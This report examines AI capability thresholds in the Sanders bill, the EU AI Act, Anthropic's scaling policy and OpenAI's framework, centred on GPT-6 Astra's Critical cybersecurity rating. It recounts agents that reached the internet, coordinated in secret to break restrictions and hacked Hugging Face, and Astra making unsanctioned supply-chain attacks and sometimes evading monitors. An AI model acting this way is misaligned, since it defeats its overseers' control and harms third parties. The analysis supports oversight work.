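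The sponsors may not see this as a flaw, because they want to stop the leading companies now. To make their case, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites an incident in July in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to a task they had been given. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards, but the sponsors argue that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Casar told reporters that no other industry sets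 its own limits based on its own tolerance for risk.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a Google DeepMind engineer who support the bill. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. The broader bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it.

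The July breach is a strong argument for regulation, and the traits describe the danger much more closely than "AGI" does. But a threshold that existing systems have already passed works as an immediate ban, and Congress would need to debate it as one, including what should happen to models that millions of people already use. The bill would also pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written clear rules. If today's best models have a banned trait, they would remain illegal after the pause until their developers removed it under the department's supervision.

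### Counting operations

The sponsors of the pause defined advanced AI by the amount of computation used to train it. According to Stan, the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication). The European Union's AI Act had already used the same figure. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26, and reserve their heaviest duties for large companies.

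Developers can estimate the number before training starts. For a typical language model,

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts it. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the European threshold and well under half of California's.

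Measuring the computing power used in training is much easier than running any test described so far. It needs no human baseline, secret tasks or harness, and a developer can't lower the result by making a half-hearted attempt. People still disagree about what to count, such as failed experiments or the computing power another model used to write training data. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so a model can cross the threshold after its first version is finished.

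The European Act uses computing power only as an indicator of capability, and it defines the capability itself less clearly. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever the most advanced models improve, but the computing threshold stays the same. When the Act came into force in August 2024, few models had passed 10^25. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The threshold now covers many models that are far less capable than the most advanced ones.

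A computing-power threshold also misses some models it was meant to cover, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that pace had continued, a model trained in December 2026 with about 9 × 10^23 operations could match one trained in August 2024 with 10^25. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it may not hold for dangerous abilities.

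Developers' choices after training can matter as much as the training itself. Using more computing power to answer questions raised o3's score on ARC-AGI-1, and better harnesses raised GPT-5.6 Sol's on ARC-AGI-3, without adding to the operations used in training.

The European Act partly allows for these faults. The Commission, the EU's executive, can change the number, and it can designate a model below the threshold as risky. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. The consequences of meeting the threshold are also moderate, so a false alarm means paperwork and testing for the developer. Within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission. It then has to test the model, manage its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

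The Sanders bill would impose a complete pause at the same threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would cover even a new model no more capable than one from 2023. Computing power is a rough indicator of capability, which is acceptable for deciding which developers to inspect but much less so for ordering them to stop.

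It also matters when the duties begin. Constantin points out that the Commission can use its own powers to evaluate a model only once it is on the market. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a US Senate bill that has not become law, defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so purely internal use would not count. The July breach involved agents that OpenAI was running itself.

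### Astra under each rule

These rules would treat Astra differently. Aidan Clark of OpenAI told reporters that the first stage of Astra's training used more than 100,000 chips. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cautious guess for recent hardware, Astra would have passed the European threshold in under three days and California's in about a month.

| Rule | Did Astra pass? | Link to danger | What would follow |
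|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, in the October 2025 contract | Unknown without a declaration and a verdict | None intended | Microsoft loses its exclusivity and revenue share |
| Precursor traits, in the Sanders bill | Very probably, going by the sponsors' description of current models | Close, but with no pass marks | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy it |
| 10^25 operations, in the Sanders bill | Almost certainly | Loose | Work stops until the new department has rules |
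| 10^25 operations, in the EU AI Act | Almost certainly | Loose | Testing, security and reporting |

The US government reviewed Astra before its release and, according to Brockman, asked for no changes. The review was voluntary, and its terms expressly ruled out treating it as official clearance. One of OpenAI's own thresholds had the most visible effect on the release. The company had announced that Astra reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and both versions of the model blocked access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

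## When tests cannot settle whether a threshold is passed: Anthropic's policy

In the three years to July 2026, Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first company safety framework. During that time, the company often had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold when its tests could not settle the question.

### Half the tasks

The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale inspired by the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's models at the time were ASL-2. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it could seriously help people do harm, such as making a biological weapon, or if it had abilities that could lead to *autonomous replication*, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running without human help.

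A model would pass the autonomy threshold if it completed "at least 50% of the tasks", according to a reader who quoted the policy in a discussion of Anthropic's 2024 rewrite. The tasks stood in for work that would take an expert two to eight hours. GovAI, a research organisation, recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic also intended its tests to give a warning while a model was still short of the dangerous level by the equivalent of a sixfold increase in computing power.

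Much of this proved hard to carry out. In its review of the first year, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the placeholder tasks with ones it considered better. Some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because it could not predict the effect of more computing power with any confidence. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

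In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the fixed tests. It now had to make a case, from the best evidence available at the time, that each model was far enough below every threshold. It argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or give warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It also turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but not ASL-3 safeguards, because it no longer thought the abilities it had listed in 2023 required them.

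The reader who had quoted the 50% rule thought this much worse than the first version, which had let Anthropic decide afterwards that a test was too cautious, and so "retroactively declare red lines green", but had at least aimed for conditions that a specific test result would trigger. Another reader pointed out that the old policy had not fixed its tests in full detail either, and that the chief executive's new role was to approve or reject a finding that a model was below a threshold. The first reader accepted both corrections but kept the main objection, that the trigger now depended on an internal process outsiders could not see.

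That objection is fair, but the old rule would not have lasted, because a pass mark of 50% means little when the tasks change within a year. The critic also overlooked a protection in the rewritten policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states that if the company cannot show a model to be safely below a threshold, it will "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", so uncertainty was a reason for more safeguards.

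### ASL-3 as a precaution

Anthropic first relied on this rule for biology. The threshold, called CBRN-3, was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The baseline was what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that this comparison was hard to make in practice.

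In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards without having established that any model had crossed the threshold. The most important were *classifiers*, separate programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Earlier that month Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 standard so that protection against theft no longer had to stop employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights. It reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the classifiers than through theft. This makes sense for biology, but it means that safety depends more on the classifiers. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in the classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

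When Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not use those results to argue strongly that the risk was high either. Safety researchers distinguish between *rule-out evidence*, which is strong enough to show that a model has not reached a threshold, and *rule-in evidence*, which is strong enough to show that it has. A test can be very good at providing one kind of evidence and poor at providing the other.

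Suppose that before testing there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A quick test catches 95% of dangerous models, but 30% of safe models also do well on it, because they know plenty of biology without being able to guide anyone through making a weapon. Out of 1,000 such models, we would expect these results:

| | Does well on the test | Does badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 190 | 10 | 200 |
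| Safe | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 430 | 570 | 1,000 |

If the model does badly, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 10 in 570, or 1.8%, and the company can reasonably stop testing. If it does well, the chance rises only to 190 in 430, or 44%, so the company has learned a good deal but still does not know whether the model is dangerous.

As models learn more biology, the test becomes less useful even for ruling out danger. If 90% of safe models did well on it, a model that did well would have a 21% chance of being dangerous, almost the same as before the test. A poor result would still be reassuring, but it would be very rare.

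To raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 44% to 90%, the company would need a second test that separates dangerous models from safe ones much better than the first. Dangerous models would have to do well on it about eleven times as often as safe ones. If it caught 80% of dangerous models, it could wrongly flag only 7% of safe ones. Another set of biology questions is unlikely to separate them that well, because a safe model that knew the answers to the first set will probably know the answers to the second.

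Anthropic therefore supported a large wet-lab trial, which tests what people can do in a real laboratory. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. A finding that the old model could help amateurs build a weapon would still be useful, because its more capable successors probably could too, but a finding that it could not would reveal little about the newer models.

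A company can still make a sensible decision when the chance that a model is dangerous is 44%. If safeguards would prevent the harm entirely, they are worth having as long as the harm from leaving a dangerous model unguarded is more than about 1.3 times the cost of guarding a safe one (56/44). The harm from a biological weapon is vastly more than 1.3 times the cost of a set of classifiers. At 1.8%, the harm would have to be 56 times the cost, which may also be true of a weapon that could cause a pandemic, so cheap safeguards can still be worth having even after a bad result on the test.

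It is hard to persuade anyone else with a figure of 44%. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would convince other companies and governments to act as well. It reports that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A precautionary rule works for a company that has already decided to be cautious, but a competitor that wants to avoid the expense can point to the other 56%.

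### From a junior researcher to twice the pace

Biology at least kept roughly the same threshold. For AI that can do AI research, the wording changed repeatedly:

| Version | What a model or the company has to reach |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Half of a set of tasks related to autonomous replication |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Independently doing complex AI research that usually takes human expertise |
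| 2.1 (March 2025) | *AI R&D-4*: doing all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. *AI R&D-5*: dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or doubling the pace of progress expected without AI's help |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much |

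Anthropic quantified the AI R&D-5 threshold, which was two years' progress in one year. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, while better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 and improvements after training a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 35 a year. Two years' progress at that rate is a factor of 35², which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

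Nobody needed to test directly for either of these thresholds while models were weak. Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This was a rule-out test, because a model that cannot do these tasks cannot replace a researcher. Once models can do them, the test gives little evidence about whether either threshold has been passed.

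By early 2026 Anthropic was close to the point where tests could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that this protection would not depend on judging whether the model had crossed the threshold.

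Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole set of thresholds and dropped the one based on replacing a junior researcher. A threshold for models that could sabotage high-stakes work served part of the same purpose. But the remaining threshold for AI research was far higher, since it required a model to replace every researcher. Anthropic noted that it might make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

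### METR's time horizon

METR produces the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle. foxphilip describes the calculation in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each of many tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and estimates how the model's chance of success depends on the human time. The model's *time horizon* is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

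The estimate comes from fitting a curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Suppose a model has a four-hour horizon and β is 1. Its chance of success is 88% on a one-hour task, 73% on a two-hour task and 27% on an eight-hour task, so it still fails at many tasks much shorter than four hours. METR also publishes horizons at 80% reliability, which would be about an hour and a half for this model.

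The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. It does not mean the model works for that long, or that it could do half of what an employee does in four hours. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas real jobs depend on colleagues and unwritten knowledge.

Saturation also makes it harder to estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, because METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, of which only 31 took eight hours or more. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, those few long tasks and the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length determine its estimated horizon. By March, METR was warning that its estimates had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis.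 Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. A METR employee expected horizons of over 100 hours by the end of the year and doubted that colleagues could make suitable tasks fast enough to measure them (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR produced harder tasks, which would take people far longer than the original ones. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, a horizon grows from two hours to eight, the full range of Anthropic's checkpoint, in eight months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research depends on were still growing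 fast.

The full title of their study adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had included work that depends on judgement, because much of research does. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had found much the same when it gave models its own staff's work. These results are good evidence against the claim that AI can already replace all of Anthropic's researchers. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI can double the pace of research, the other half of the threshold, because AI could do the checkable parts very fast while people supplied the judgement.

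### 1.97

Because tasks could no longer settle whether a threshold had been passed, Anthropic turned to measuring the pace of progress. Version 3.0 of its policy described compressing two years of progress into one, and readers asked whether this meant doubling the improvement of the models or the productivity of the researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies the improvement of the models. If their abilities would normally grow in a year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, the threshold is a year's growth equivalent to an 81-fold (9²) increase.

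Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the choice of reading matters greatly. Progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments, which AI assistance does not increase. She estimates that doubling overall progress would have taken a four- to ninefold increase in researchers' effective labour at first, and would take perhaps a tenfold increase now, because the easier discoveries are running out. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain. Her estimates rest on a very simple economic model, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But even if the gain were only a quarter of what the staff reported, the company would have passed the threshold on the reading it rejected.

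Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the test stricter in two ways. Progress now had to be double the fastest pace the company had sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, as well as double the expected pace. If the expected pace were 9-fold a year and the fastest had been 12-fold, the mark would rise from 81-fold (9 × 9) to 144-fold (12 × 12). The trend also had to seem "likely to lead" to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 had required only that it "could lead" to it.

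In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

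METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

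A METR team then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

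With a range that wide, arguing over whether the true figure is 1.97 or 2.03 is pointless. Anthropic had chosen a threshold more precise than anything it could measure. The threshold also concerns models' abilities as a whole, while most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI improves fastest. Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

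People who looked at this evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published part that the company had already met it.

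Under the 2025 rule, a plausible case that the threshold had been passed would have been enough, because a company that could not show it was below the threshold had to act as if it were above. The 2026 versions reverse this for AI research. The threshold is met "if we determine" that it is, so unresolved doubt leaves the company below it. Anthropic kept the lower standard for causation, since it need only be "plausible" that AI caused the doubling in pace. An expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, but Anthropic still has to conclude that the pace has doubled or will double.

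METR had already criticised this kind of judgement in the spring. Anthropic's February report called the risk from automated research "very low", and METR wrote in its review that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. After discussions with Anthropic, METR expected the company to revise the public version.

### What follows from crossing

Version 3.0 changed the consequences at least as much as the thresholds. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic had a model that needed ASL-3 protection and could not provide it or an equivalent stopgap, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until security was good enough. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor was going ahead without similar safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged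 the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

The exception in that footnote has become the general approach. Anthropic now writes that, acting alone, it "cannot commit to following" its recommendations for the whole industry. It publishes goals for better safeguards and grades itself on them, but they are not binding. It promises to delay a model that crosses the threshold for AI research only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. It has not promised to wait if several companies are level and one of them is careless, which is when a pause would have the greatest downsides.

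Critics, including the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, describe this as a retreat. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections several times in the August report without changing its conclusions. He also finds it odd that the main risks the report covers do not include cyberattacks, for which OpenAI has a threshold.

Anthropic replies that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose influence. It also doubts that anyone could have kept the old promises at higher levels. The research organisation RAND has described security good enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model as "currently not possible". Anthropic could technically have kept its promises by defining the higher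 safety levels to be easy to meet, but it argues that admitting the problem was more honest. In version 3.1 it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

The point about security is strong, because a promise that nobody can keep gives no protection. The argument about competitors is a weaker reason for changing the policy when Anthropic did, since the company acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and the old footnote already covered it. Neither argument justifies counting doubt about whether a model has passed the AI research threshold in favour of carrying on. Anthropic could treat a doubtful case as a crossing and respond with more monitoring or an outside review instead of a pause.

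The firmest requirement now attached to the threshold is an outside review. If a model crosses the threshold and the public risk report omits information readers need to judge its conclusions, Anthropic must show independent experts an almost complete version and let them publish their view. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, can also demand a review even if no model has crossed the threshold. METR carried out its autumn review while Anthropic still maintained that it had not reached the threshold.

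## When a threshold is declared passed: OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

Anthropic maintained through the summer of 2026 that its models had not quite reached its threshold for AI research. OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and released the model to the public two days later. Google DeepMind's framework adds an earlier alert that a model can trigger before it reaches the dangerous level.

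### High and Critical

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it rated high or lower.

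In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lower ratings and redefined the others. A model is now High if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ratings apply to three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without human help |
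| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

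The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI calls these Tracked Categories, and that a capability must meet five criteria to count as a relevant risk, including that OpenAI can measure it. Dangers that OpenAI understands less well, such as autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), are Research Categories and have no thresholds yet. Persuasion is no longer on either list.

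The evidence for a rating comes from automated tests, which OpenAI can repeat often, and from slower assessments by experts. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, reviews this evidence and recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders decide. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, it must also do this during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model, and it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard.

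*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet decided how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The omission was understandable in 2025, when no model was near that level, but it meant OpenAI would probably write the standard with a particular model waiting for release, when it would have the most to lose from strict requirements. The framework also doesn't specify when risks count as "sufficiently minimized." *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly.

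### High as a precaution

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its models were approaching its High threshold in biology. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, so this was a precaution, like Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 two months earlier.

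OpenAI's rating for cybersecurity followed the same course. In December 2025 the company warned that its upcoming models would probably pose a high risk (Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025)). Its models' success rate on puzzles that involve breaking into a practice system had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High without definitive evidence that it could automate a whole attack. In March, GPT-5.4 became the first general-purpose model to be treated the same way.

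OpenAI announced each of these first High ratings on the day it released the model. The ratings brought more monitoring, more refusals and special access for vetted users, but they did not stop any of the releases. This is consistent with the framework, which lets OpenAI release a model rated High once it considers the safeguards good enough.

### The grounds for calling Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) counts a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers don't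 yet know about. The second is that, given only a general goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version, still far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both through previously unknown flaws.

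These results are impressive, but they do not match the first condition exactly. The framework gives no number for "many" systems, and a browser and an operating system are only two. An outside test shows similar unevenness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
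|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A company that wanted to avoid a Critical rating could have cited the Elite row to argue that Astra was still only High. OpenAI interpreted the vague wording cautiously, which is to its credit, although a Critical rating also advertises the model's power.

### Zero Energy

Three months later, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, produced better evidence on the second condition. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy for models to attack. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in, and its defences were much stronger. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

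Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated equipment fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped in any of the runs. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

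Twelve successes in twelve runs leave little doubt that the model can reliably defeat this network. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding every time. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about other companies' networks.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than the institute had intended. A real intruder would have had to obtain that access and might have set off an alarm while doing so. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

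The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. This was the right way to test whether a model has a capability, because safeguards can fail and anyone who stole the model could remove them. Whether the public version is safe depends on how well the safeguards work, which requires a different test. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) distinguishes between these questions by stating that its results do not reflect public use.

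The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. By then, GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for three months. Because of the setup error and the lack of defenders, Zero Energy may not have been a fully "hardened" target. Still, the models found ways in that its designers had not put there, which is close to what the second condition describes.

### From suspicion to release in 27 days

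Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating could have meant a complete halt while the company worked out its standard, but the order of events meant that a halt was never required. In August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security rules and let the rest continue. By the time it declared that the level had been reached, it had chosen the safeguards, and it judged them sufficient for release in the same announcement. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, by contrast, being unable to rule out a threshold had the same effect as crossing it.

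OpenAI nevertheless isolated the computers that ran Astra more strictly and, from 7 August, monitored every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. When OpenAI released Astra, it initially restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

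OpenAI had to guard against both people misusing Astra and Astra attacking systems on its own. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards had to catch the rest. To test whether the models would attack systems on their own, OpenAI gave them very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

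Later in September the UK institute found that, in simulations, Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did (AI Security Institute). This is compatible with the earlier, more favourable finding, because a model can behave well in one kind of test and badly in another, but OpenAI had based its release decision partly on the favourable one. Monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified the release, yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

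OpenAI had described the dangerous capability in detail in its published framework, but its only standard for releasing the safeguarded model was "sufficiently minimized", and OpenAI itself judged whether Astra met it. Outsiders also could not be sure how OpenAI organised this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

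### What actually stopped the work

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026, and only some of the interruptions followed from the Critical threshold:

| When | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | Its agents had hacked Hugging Face |
| From 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out Critical |
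| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned training run | The breach and the possible Critical rating |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Reported on 28 September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach. The breach occurred during internal testing, and OpenAI's own tests later indicated that the safeguards it was then using in its public products would have prevented it. The Preparedness Framework had required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and no model had that rating in July. The threshold therefore did not help prevent an accident that models rated High could already cause.

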